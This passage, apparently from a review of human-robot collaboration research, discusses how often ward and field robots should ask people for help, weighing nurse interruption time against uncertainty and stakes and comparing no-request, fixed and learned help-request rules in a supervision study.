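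A robot that keeps asking questions could defeat its own purpose. In the Boston simulation, nine robots on a floor each handled about 62 requests in 12 hours. If they asked a 20-second question about every request, nurses would spend about three hours a day answering, compared with about nine minutes if they asked about one in twenty.

Counting seconds probably understates the burden of interruptions, because people get tired of them. Walker and colleagues treat human patience as a limited resource that the planner should account for, like the lifts in a building. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) builds this into the robot's rule for asking questions. The penalty for asking is high just after the previous question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the current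 penalty.

This would space the questions out, but the rule measures only uncertainty, not what is at stake. A 20% chance that the antibiotics are for sepsis counts the same as a 20% chance that a patient wants the blue blanket. A ward robot would do better to compare the rising penalty for asking with the weighted minutes an answer could save. *REALM* (2025) also considers how much work each kind of help requires of the person, since pressing a button is much less trouble than taking over the controls.

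Well-timed questions can reduce people's work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and also checked objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked whenever it had been stuck or made no progress for several seconds. In the third, it used a learned rule to ask when it was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be able to help.

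| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked, presumably because people had to keep watching it. The robot asked less often with the learned rule than with the fixed one, and a larger share of its requests led to progress (63% compared with 47%).

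These participants had agreed to supervise a robot, though, whereas a nurse has patients to look after. Even with the learned rule, the robot asked for help about once a minute, which would be far too often on a ward.
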